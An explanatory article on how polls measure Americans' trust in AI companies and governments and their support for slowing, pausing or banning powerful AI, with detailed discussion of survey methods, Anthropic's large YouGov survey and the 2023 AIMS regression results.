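# Public Trust in Powerful AI and Support for Halting It

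## What it means to trust AI, to halt it, and to measure either

Powerful AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones that people expect to follow. A few companies build it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some people expect it to bring new medicines and cheap expert advice. Others fear that it will help someone make a biological weapon, or that its makers will lose control of it. Governments have to decide how much of its development to allow and on what terms, and pollsters now ask the public what it would decide.

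Pollsters ask whom people trust with AI and what they want done about it, which can be anything from a shutdown mechanism to a legal prohibition. "Trust" and "stop" are vague, so a headline about either means little unless the reader knows whom people trust and what they want stopped. It also matters who answers. Developers are people who work at companies building powerful AI. They overlap with AI experts but are not the same group, since many experts work at universities. Outsiders are everyone who does not build AI, including members of Congress and policy specialists as well as the general public.

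### Trust in systems, companies and governments

*Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) starts from a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. With AI, there are several such parties. A patient who relies on a chatbot's reading of a blood test trusts an AI system. Someone who expects OpenAI to hold back a dangerous model trusts a company. Someone who expects Congress to write a sensible rule, and an agency to enforce it, trusts a government. Trust in a company or a government is institutional trust, which is confidence that the institution will act competently and in one's interest.

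Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, separated these three objects before asking how trust relates to support for regulation. They reasoned that people who trust government should be more willing to let it make more rules, while people who trust the companies that must follow those rules should see less need for them. A question about "trust in AI" that combined the two could therefore show no relationship with support for regulation, because the opposing effects cancelled out.

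Trust in one object also does not reliably carry over to another. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a study of Denmark and Romania, makes this point about institutions and AI, and warns that a question on whether AI regulation is adequate measures something narrower than general trust in public institutions. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) describe two routes to a favourable view of AI. On the "stewardship" route, people like AI because they trust institutions to govern it. On the "substitution" route, people like AI because they distrust institutions and imagine that a machine would be cleaner than the officials or editors it replaces. Both groups give the same survey answer, and Flanders and Nungsari concede that their data cannot tell the two apart, since nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution.

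An expert group advising the European Commission named AI technology itself as a thing to trust, alongside the organisations behind it and the wider social system around it. Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an object of trust. *In AI We Trust* argues that trust is a human moral activity, and that people who treat software as a party to it are mistakenly imagining machines as people. The objection has some force, but the survey answers still have value, because respondents who call a system trustworthy may only mean that it is reliable, which is worth asking about.

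People can trust the same thing in one respect and not in another. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, cites a standard view that someone is worth trusting if they have competence, good will towards the person relying on them, and integrity. A respondent may think a company is brilliant at building AI and for that very reason not want it to build AI without oversight.

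### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted, and polls can measure only the attitude. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that trust polls have their uses, but "absolutely no point" as a guide to whether trusting is a good idea in complex matters. O'Neill says people should want to trust the trustworthy and mistrust the rest.

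Maggetti sets this out as a grid for AI systems, and it carries over to companies without much strain:

| | Deserves trust | Does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust: errors and abuses go unchecked |
| **People distrust it** | Unwarranted distrust: a good system goes to waste | Warranted distrust: sensible caution |

Low trust is therefore not necessarily a problem to fix. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti complain that the debate is full of proposals for raising public trust in AI, often with no regard to whether the systems deserve it. Maggetti recommends "watchful trust" towards regulators and other public bodies, meaning trust combined with vigilant oversight. This attitude is hard to measure in a poll because two people who share it may answer differently, one choosing "somewhat trust" and the other "somewhat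 distrust".

### Kinds of halt

"Halt" serves as the umbrella word for any stop, partial or full, to building or running AI. Proposals that go under that heading differ enormously in what they would end. In rough order of severity:

| Kind | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | An AI system that is already running, if somebody uses the switch | Until somebody restarts it |
| Withdrawal | Use of a released model, by the developer's choice or a government's order | Until the developer or government restores it |
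| Slowdown | Nothing; development continues at a deliberately lower pace | As long as the policy lasts |
| Pause | Development of AI above some level | A set time, or until developers meet a condition |
| Ban | Development of a class of AI, by law | Permanently, or until developers meet stated conditions |

An off switch is a requirement on how companies build AI, like the requirement that cars have brakes, so a person can want one and also want AI to advance as fast as possible. The term "off switch" is vague, though. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on a survey of American voters, lists three places where control could act: access to the specialised chips that AI needs, the deployed model itself, or the data centre's power and network connections. Acting on the model can mean revoking customers' access to it, which is hard to distinguish from withdrawing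 the model.

The line between a pause and a ban is also blurry. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which another pollster could have called a pause. Some respondents probably react to the word "ban" because it sounds final. To compare such proposals, readers need to know which systems the rule covers, what would lift it, and who decides that the condition has been met. Which systems are covered matters most for superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A ban on anything stronger than today's models would block the next release, while a ban on superintelligence would leave today's chatbots on sale, and perhaps several generations of their successors.

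The severity of a restriction also depends on whether the government enforces it. Bullock and colleagues class slowing AI down as "soft" regulation and banning it as "strong", but they assume that the government does not directly enforce the slowdown. A slowdown enforced with inspectors and fines would fall between the two.

### How a survey produces a number

Pollsters estimate what a country thinks by questioning about a thousand people. AAPOR (2022), the professional association of American pollsters, describes two ways of finding them. For a probability sample, the pollster starts with a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all residential addresses, and picks from it at random. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, often through a website. An online survey can use either method, because some pollsters recruit people at random by post and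 then question them over the internet.

Neither method produces a fully representative sample, so pollsters weight the answers. If young adults make up 20% of the population but only 100 of 1,000 respondents, the pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else slightly less than once to restore the right proportions. The result then depends more on which 100 young adults happened to respond.

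Sampling error is the name for that luck. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give some answer, the usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters normally quote it for $p = 0.5$. For the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 respondents, it is about ±3.1 percentage points.

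The institute reported a margin of error of ±4.2 points, compared with ±3.09 for a simple random sample of the same size. If it calculated its figure in the usual way, the difference comes from weighting. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, and (4.2/3.09)² is about 1.85, so weighting increased the variance by about 85%. The 1,007 weighted interviews therefore carried roughly as much information as 544 from a simple random sample. That loss is fairly large but not surprising, since the institute adjusted for gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Margins for subgroups are wider. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives ±6.9 points for a group of 200.

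A more basic difficulty is that the institute drew its respondents from opt-in panels. The formula assumes that everyone had a known chance of selection, and nobody knows the chance that a given person joins a panel. AAPOR therefore holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to such polls. The pollster Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes its verdict that reporting one is "misleading". AAPOR's current rules are a little softer and let opt-in pollsters publish a measure of precision if they also explain the statistical model behind it.

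Even for a flawless random sample, ±4.2 would cover only chance variation in who was selected, not bias from question wording or from the kind of person who joins a panel and stays on it. If panel members are 5 points warier of AI than the public, even after weighting, the typical error is √(5² + 2.1²), or 5.4 points, where 2.1 is the approximate standard error behind the ±4.2 margin. Doubling the sample would reduce that only to about 5.2. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" based on the largest combined error that could plausibly arise. AAPOR says nobody can measure the other errors. Both can be right, since it is possible to set an upper limit on an error without knowing its size, but few readers of polls ever see such a limit.

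### What the question does to the answer

Question wording can change a poll result much more than sampling error does. In January 2003, 68% of people polled by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. Pew's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that researchers can test for such effects by giving each version to a random half of the sample, so that any difference beyond chance must come from the wording.

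Agree-or-disagree questions can also overstate agreement, because some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Pew notes that this tendency, called acquiescence, is more common among less educated and less informed respondents. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* applies the point to conspiracy theories, where a researcher who asks people whether they agree with a false claim will count some habitual agreers as believers. Asking people whether they agree that "companies should not build AI until it is safe" could inflate support in the same way. Pollsters usually address this with a forced choice, which makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, but support for an option then depends on which alternatives the pollster offers.

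Many respondents will have no settled view of superintelligence before somebody asks. Flanders and Nungsari cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that ordinary people's attitudes are less consistent with one another than those of political elites. People without a prior view can still answer by forming an opinion on the spot from whatever the question supplies. A "not sure" option lets them avoid this, but the reported level of support then depends on whether the pollster counts those answers. If 60% favour a policy, 20% oppose it and 20% are not sure, a pollster who drops the unsure can truthfully report 75% support among those with an opinion.

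A sponsor with a cause can usually sway a poll's results through its choice of question, without falsifying anything. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires pollsters to name the sponsor and, if different, the original source of the money. They must also publish the exact wording of the questions, any earlier material that might have influenced the answers, and the steps they took to keep out bots.

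### Opinion and the right to rule

A poll majority for a halt does not by itself give anyone the authority to impose one. That authority depends on legitimacy, which means that people accept a rule or ruler's right to be obeyed, even if they dislike the result. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used Abraham Lincoln's phrases to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy is government "by the people," in which the governed have a say and decisions reflect what they want. Output legitimacy is government "for the people," in which decisions solve shared problems without oppressing minorities.

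In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the procedure that connects participation to results. It depends on whether decision-makers answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they reached the decision, and whether the people affected could get a hearing. Schmidt and Wood (2019) explain in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that scholars often assume good results can make up for a lack of participation, or the reverse. Procedure can't substitute for either, but it can discredit both when it is bad. A government could stop a dangerous AI model with public support and still damage its own authority by refusing to give reasons.

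Polls are mainly evidence about input legitimacy, and only partial evidence. Scharpf warns that majority rule presupposes a majority that considers the minority's welfare, and people who see themselves as one community. He also points out that a decision in one country can affect people in another who had no vote on it, as a halt to AI used worldwide plainly would. In *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, Scharpf (2007) adds that legitimacy has to secure voluntary compliance with unwelcome rules, but the beliefs people profess to an interviewer are only loosely related to how they behave. For a halt to AI, much of the compliance would have to come from developers, who are a tiny fraction of any national sample.

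## Whom Americans trust to decide about AI: Anthropic's survey of 52,000 people

In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in the United States for Anthropic, which published the results in June 2026 as the Anthropic Public Record. Respondents were aged 16 or older and came from YouGov's online panel. Anthropic (2026) wanted figures for every state, so YouGov aimed for about 1,000 interviews in most states, regardless of population. It then weighted the answers by state, age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity, but not by past vote. The national margin of error is only ±0.6 points, so most of the uncertainty about the national figures comes from who joins the panel and how Anthropic worded its questions.

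### Companies, governments and experts

Anthropic asked whom people trust to make decisions about the development and use of AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. The percentages include people who answered "don't know," so the other 85% do not necessarily distrust AI companies.

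Other pollsters have asked similar questions in different words. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey on who should write the rules for AI and who should test systems before release, in which respondents could name more than one body. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults from a randomly recruited panel how much confidence they had in companies and in the government (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). In May 2026, Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults for the Washington AI Network, a policy forum, which published the results as *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

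| Survey | What respondents judged | Companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% federal, 19% state and local | 43% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should write the rules | 53% companies together, 16% each company for itself | 54% | – |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test systems | 37% each company | 48% | 72% |
| Pew Research Center | At least some confidence | 33% to develop and use AI responsibly | 25% to regulate AI effectively | – |
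| Washington AI Network | Trust "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI | 13% for company chiefs ("a lot" only) | 36% Congress, 41% states | 54% (scientists) |

Experts rank first in every poll that offered them as an option. The order of companies and government is much less consistent across polls. Pew found companies 8 points ahead of government, perhaps because some people think the companies mean well enough and the government can't regulate effectively. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review, reports the same order in a 2020 American survey, in which respondents trusted the military and university researchers most to develop AI, and trusted technology companies more than government institutions. Anthropic's finding that companies rank last, by four or five points, therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but the finding that trust in both is low is more reliable.

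The Gallup figures also make the 15% harder to interpret. About half of Americans were happy for companies to write shared rules together, while 16% would let each company write its own. People seem to object more to a company deciding alone than to companies having any part in the decision. They also tend to doubt the companies' motives more than their abilities. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 71% thought AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances, and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power. The shares add up to 149%, so at least 49% of respondents believed both.

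### Support for government involvement, by party

Only 20% of respondents trust the federal government to make decisions about AI, but 71% said it should be involved in AI's development and regulation. These answers are compatible, since people can want the government to check companies without trusting it much. Wanting the government involved also doesn't have to mean wanting it to have a large role. When Anthropic asked about eight specific areas, majorities wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

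A choice experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) somewhat supports this reading. Respondents chose between hypothetical ways to regulate AI, and those with high trust in technology companies still slightly preferred government to private authority.

By party, 79% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans wanted government involvement. Anthropic presents this as a bipartisan majority, which it is, but the size of the gap between the parties depends on the question:

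- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an opt-in survey from July and August 2026, has 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation, a gap of 5 points.
- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points.
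- In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans say the government is not doing enough, a gap of 29 points.

The parties nearly agree on what government should do but differ much more about what it has done so far, which is unsurprising under a Republican president.

### Why 27% for slowing AI is not a measure of support

Anthropic also asked respondents to pick from a list their top three actions for ensuring that companies develop AI in humanity's interest. Making companies legally liable for harm came first with 47%, and 44% wanted companies to put safety ahead of growth. 29% chose watchdogs with real power and independence from the industry, and 27% chose slowing down development to make AI safer.

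The 27% figure measures how many respondents made a slowdown a priority, and the other 73% may include people who also support one. Respondents could choose at most three actions, so anyone who liked four had to drop one, and someone who wants to slow AI down may still think that lawsuits and inspectors would do more good. A support-or-oppose question lets respondents approve as many actions as they like, so its figures will normally be higher, though Anthropic's data don't show by how much.

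The options also overlap. A person who wants companies to take more time could reasonably choose "safety over growth", "slowing", or both. The published percentages imply that between 44% and 71% of respondents picked at least one of the two. Vigers and Lall asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That question presents a slowdown as a possible consequence of keeping something popular, so the 80% is no better a measure of support for slowing than the 27%.

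Anthropic used a different format to ask about fears, letting respondents flag as many of 20 possible harms as they liked and counting anyone at least "somewhat worried". Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (losing the ability to think for oneself) 56% and misinformation 52%. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* notes that a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. This matches the 27% for slowing only by coincidence, and the question formats are too different to compare the two figures. Still, much of the caution about AI probably has little to do with the loss of control that worries many advocates of a halt.

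### A developer as pollster

The survey found that 15% of people trust AI companies. Anthropic, itself an AI company, paid for the survey, but bias in its favor would probably have raised that number, and independent polls also find low trust.

Anthropic's interests are easier to see in how it presented the results and in the question format it chose. The announcement links the results to Anthropic's own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing and government authority to block or recall dangerous AI deployments. Because Anthropic already favours such rules, it benefits from evidence that the public wants outside oversight. It also has a commercial interest in a low figure for slowing AI, and the top-three format produces one. Anthropic used the same format to ask about people's hopes, so the choice isn't evidence of intent, but the commercial interest and the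 format's effect both matter to anyone quoting the 27%.

The 15% figure is for AI companies in general. A later survey by CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about individual chief executives. More than three in four did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), and roughly 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Many respondents may have barely known Amodei's name or company, since only 6% of adults told Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they ever used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The result therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic's safety-minded reputation has backfired.

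### More use, no more trust

Opinion has moved since the Anthropic survey. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults. Of these, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025, and 27% had used it to analyze data, up from 17%. But only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% the year before.

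Quinnipiac University also asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Just 5% said yes in both years. The share saying no rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who said they didn't know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%. The simplest explanation is that people who had no view formed a negative one. Those who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to say no, at 64%, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. By September, Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

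Gallup and Bentley University's business school have also tracked, since 2023, whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The question covers banks and retailers as well as AI developers. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Trust fell much more steeply among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remain the most trusting political group, though their trust fell from 41% to 35%.

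Young adults are among the keenest users of AI, so their distrust does not fit the expectation that familiarity builds trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination in Pew's data. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

### What heavy users think, and why

About 6% of Anthropic's respondents were what it calls "integrated users", people who used AI at least once a day for work and at least once a day for personal purposes. They trusted every institution on the list, including AI companies, more than other respondents did, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. Yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, close to the 71% of all respondents who did, and they wanted it in much the same areas.

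Other surveys broadly confirm this, with a somewhat larger gap on regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of June and July 2026, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Heavy users differ more from other people on whether to trust a company or a politician. The Washington AI Network poll asked adults whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, and they preferred their member of Congress to an AI company chief by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. People who use AI several times a day preferred the company chief by 44% to 34%, even though most heavy users in the Annenberg survey thought the government had regulated AI too little.

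Americans who use AI daily are more likely to trust it than those who never use it, but this does not show that using AI builds trust. In a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) comes close to concluding that use builds trust, saying that familiarity "appears to build confidence".

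The gap is real, but distrust could be a reason people avoid AI rather than a result of avoiding it. Of the people who don't use chatbots, 45% told Pew Research Center that distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason, and another 30% called it a minor one. If distrust keeps people away, the remaining users will be more trusting even if using AI never changed anyone's mind.

A third factor could also drive both use and trust. Anthropic's integrated users are disproportionately young, male, urban, employed and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. They also trust the federal government and international bodies more than other people do. It is hard to see how using a chatbot would cause that, and a generally trusting temperament would explain it better. Users' trust probably doesn't come from knowing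 more about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but daily users correctly judged only 49% of a set of factual statements about AI, compared with 48% for all respondents.

The flat trend in trust is only weak evidence against the idea that using AI raises trust in it. In NORC's data, about 68% of users trust AI's information at least somewhat, 48 points more than among people who never use it. Quinnipiac's share of people who had never used AI fell by 6 points in a year. If use caused the entire gap, those new users would have raised overall trust by about 3 points, too little to detect reliably between two polls of that size. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults, also found rising use and largely unchanged trust, which adds a little evidence against an effect. Settling the question would take a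 study that follows the same people as they start using AI or, better, one that gives access to a random half of them.

Anthropic attributes integrated users' lower worry to the outlook of early adopters, but it also suggests that these users may show where mainstream opinion is heading as adoption grows. These two claims conflict if early adopters differ mainly in temperament, because using the same tools will not by itself make later adopters resemble them.

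### If AI vanished tomorrow

Anthropic asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. The answers give a rough idea of who would bear some of the burden of a halt. Roughly a fifth of those worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. Since 56% were worried and 44% were not, about 26% expected significant disruption overall.

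Anthropic takes this as a sign that dependency is mostly a fear about the future. A halt would disrupt a minority of people, disproportionately those who worry less about dependency. They would have a concrete reason to resist losing AI, while many supporters of a halt would notice little change in their routines.

The 26% is probably too low by now. Rutgers found in the summer of 2026 that 27% of adults used AI every day and 31% of employed adults said their job required it. People may also overlook AI they depend on indirectly, such as through a hospital or a bank.

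Losing all AI overnight is also far more drastic than most proposals, since a pause on more powerful systems would leave today's tools running. The main downside of a pause, which the question about disruption doesn't cover, would be a delay in whatever better systems might bring. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of respondents put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI.

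## Does distrust lead people to want AI slowed or banned? The 2023 AIMS survey

Most Americans have little trust in the companies building AI, and most want the government involved. Polls that report those two shares separately don't show whether distrust makes people want AI restricted, so researchers looking for a link need to ask the same people about both. Bullock and colleagues did this with an AI safety supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank, has run since 2021. Between May and July 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's public release, 1,099 US adults completed the supplement.

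Earlier research on environmental policy found that people who trust their government are more willing to accept environmental taxes, while people who trust the fuel industry are less supportive of regulating it.

### What respondents were agreeing to

Respondents rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Support for a slowdown is the average of three of these ratings. One statement was in favor of public campaigns to slow AI development, and another was in favor of "government regulation that slows down AI development". The third was against that regulation, so Bullock and colleagues reversed its scores before averaging.

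Support for bans is also an average of three ratings, each for a statement in favour of a different ban: a ban on "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs.

The averages were 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for a ban, both a little below "somewhat agree". Respondents rated each statement separately, so these close averages don't show which they would choose. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. All these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the relationships between the answers may have changed less.

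The flipped statement also gives a rough check on acquiescence (habitual agreement). Average agreement was 4.90 with the statement supporting the regulation and 3.40 with the one opposing it. If answers were perfectly consistent, the two averages would add up to 8. They add up to 8.30, so acquiescence may have added about 0.15 points to each. That is small, but the ban statements have no flipped versions, so this check can't be done for them.

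The ban score also combines different motives. Someone might want to ban sentient AI because the AI could suffer. That was the worry behind a moratorium proposed by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the inspirations for these questions. The other two statements are much closer to a ban on superintelligence. Respondents also didn't all have the same technology in mind, since Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) deliberately left "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) undefined, as they explain in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*.

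### Trust first, then perceived risk

Bullock and colleagues measured three kinds of trust:

- **Government:** a general trust rating, plus two questions on whether governments have the power to regulate AI.
- **Companies:** a general trust rating, plus questions on whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits and whether an AI's creators can control all its versions.
- **AI technologies:** ratings of chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

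The 2023 AIMS survey measured perceived risk with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that it may harm the respondent, people in the US, and future generations.

They then used regression, which estimates how support differs between people who differ on one measure but match on the others. They added the measures in three steps. The first included only demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI, which together accounted for 8% of the variance (the differences between respondents) in support for a slowdown and 6% in support for a ban. The second step added trust, and the third added perceived risk.

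The coefficients below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. A coefficient of 0.23 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on that kind of trust scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on support, other things equal.

| | Slowdown, trust only | Slowdown, trust and risk | Ban, trust only | Ban, trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
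| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

People who distrust companies or the technology itself tend to be more supportive of slowing AI, while people who distrust government tend to be less supportive.

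Perceived risk predicts support for a slowdown or a ban much better than any kind of trust does. The difference is even clearer when perceived risk enters the calculation first. It correlates at 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for a ban (1 would be a perfect correlation), so it alone explains 36% and 41% of the variance (the correlations squared). Adding trust, demographics and all the other predictors explains only about 10 more percentage points for a slowdown and 5 for a ban.

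Adding perceived risk also removes the relationship between trust in companies and support for bans. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly because it lowers perceived risk, so people who trust the companies see less need for a ban. The data are equally consistent with the reverse, in which people who decide that AI is dangerous stop trusting the companies that build it.

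The risk and ban questions may also partly measure the same attitude. It would be odd to agree that AI will probably cause human extinction and oppose a ban on AI smarter than humans. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could also strengthen the link, because agreement raises the score on every risk statement and every ban statement. The 0.59 therefore probably somewhat overestimates how far worry leads people to support a ban.

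In the first step, people with more exposure to AI, through using AI devices or following news and stories about AI, were less supportive of a slowdown (coefficient −0.16). That difference disappeared once trust was added to the model. This suggests that why heavy users in Anthropic's survey are reluctant to slow AI down also has more to do with trust than with use itself.

### A respondent who distrusts everyone

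Many people distrust both AI companies and the government, and in the AIMS equation these two kinds of distrust work against each other.

Take a hypothetical respondent who is one standard deviation below average on all three kinds of trust, one above average on perceived risk, and average on everything else. On the original seven-point scales, that means about 2.7 for trust in government, 1.5 for companies, 2.3 for AI technologies and 6.2 for perceived risk. With the coefficients from the full slowdown equation, the sum is

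$$(-1)(0.16) + (-1)(-0.14) + (-1)(-0.18) + (1)(0.49) = 0.65$$

One standard deviation of slowdown support is 1.56 points, so the predicted score is 4.79 + 0.65 × 1.56, or about 5.8, which is close to 6 ("agree"). Perceived risk accounts for 0.49 of the 0.65. The three kinds of distrust together account for only 0.16, because distrust of government cancels half of what the other two contribute.

If the same person instead trusted government one standard deviation more than average, the sum would be 0.97 and the predicted score 6.3. The equation therefore predicts the strongest support for a slowdown among people who think AI is dangerous, distrust its makers and believe that government can do something about it.

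The equation leaves 54% of the variance unexplained, so its predictions for individual people are typically off by about 1.1 points.

### Why trust in government changes sign

The raw correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown is −0.05, which is close to zero, but the coefficient on trust in government in the trust-only regression is 0.23. Both can be right because they are based on different comparisons.

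The correlation compares people who trust government with people who don't, without accounting for their other views. Those who trust government also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI technologies (0.39), and both kinds of trust go with less support for a slowdown. The regression compares people who have the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI technologies. If two people both think AI companies are reckless, but only one believes Congress could control them, that person is more likely to want Congress to try. This difference is hard to see across the whole sample because so many people trust all three or none of them.

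The arithmetic fits. With every measure in standard deviations, the raw correlation should roughly equal the coefficient for trust in government plus what it picks up from the other two kinds of trust:

$$0.23 + (0.50)(-0.27) + (0.39)(-0.37) \approx -0.05$$

Statisticians call this suppression, because the relationship is hidden until the analysis holds the other variables fixed. Trust in companies accounts for most of the suppression. Holding only that variable fixed gives a coefficient of about 0.21, calculated from the published correlations.

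The −0.05 is the figure to use for whether supporters of a slowdown are unusually trusting of government, and they are not. The 0.23 is relevant to what might happen if trust in government rose while trust in companies and AI stayed the same, but only if the relationship is causal. If a government's success with AI also made people trust the companies more, support for a slowdown might not change at all.

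### Trust in government, or belief in its power?

Two of the three questions in the government-trust score ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules effectively, without mentioning trust. A person can believe that the government has this power and still not trust it to use that power well.

The direct trust rating averaged 3.09, well below the midpoint, while answers to the two questions about power averaged 4.79 and 4.84. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis remarked that people supported government-led regulation despite low trust in governments. The gap between the trust and power ratings may partly explain this.

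To address this problem, Bullock and colleagues reran the analysis with only the direct trust rating. In the trust-only equations, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for a slowdown and from 0.20 to 0.09 for a ban. They describe the result as consistent because both coefficients are still positive and statistically significant, but the slowdown coefficient is barely so, with a 95% range from about 0.01 to 0.17. The raw correlation between trust and support for a slowdown also becomes clearly negative, at −0.28, so people who trusted government in the ordinary sense were generally less supportive of a slowdown.

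Most of the original 0.23 therefore seems to come from belief in the government's power rather than from trust. This makes sense, since there is little point in asking for a rule that nobody can enforce.

The direct rating also has problems. Respondents were told that "AI systems include many different parts" and asked how much they trusted each, with governments on the same list as engineers, training data and algorithms. Some people may have rated governments as users or builders of AI instead of as regulators. The general rating of companies used the same format, so part of the correlation between the two ratings could reflect some respondents' tendency to give high ratings to every item.

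### One survey at one moment

None of this establishes that distrust causes people to want AI slowed or banned. Each respondent answered only once, so the data can't show whether trust or policy views changed first. Something else, such as a general dislike of big business, could also cause both the distrust and the policy views.

Asking about everything in one sitting can also make unrelated opinions look connected, because a person's mood or answering habits can affect all their answers. Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single factor dominated the responses. They found that one factor accounted for 37% of the variance, below the usual warning level of 50%, though they concede that the test isn't definitive. They also acknowledge that the questionnaire's focus on risk and safety may have influenced people's answers.

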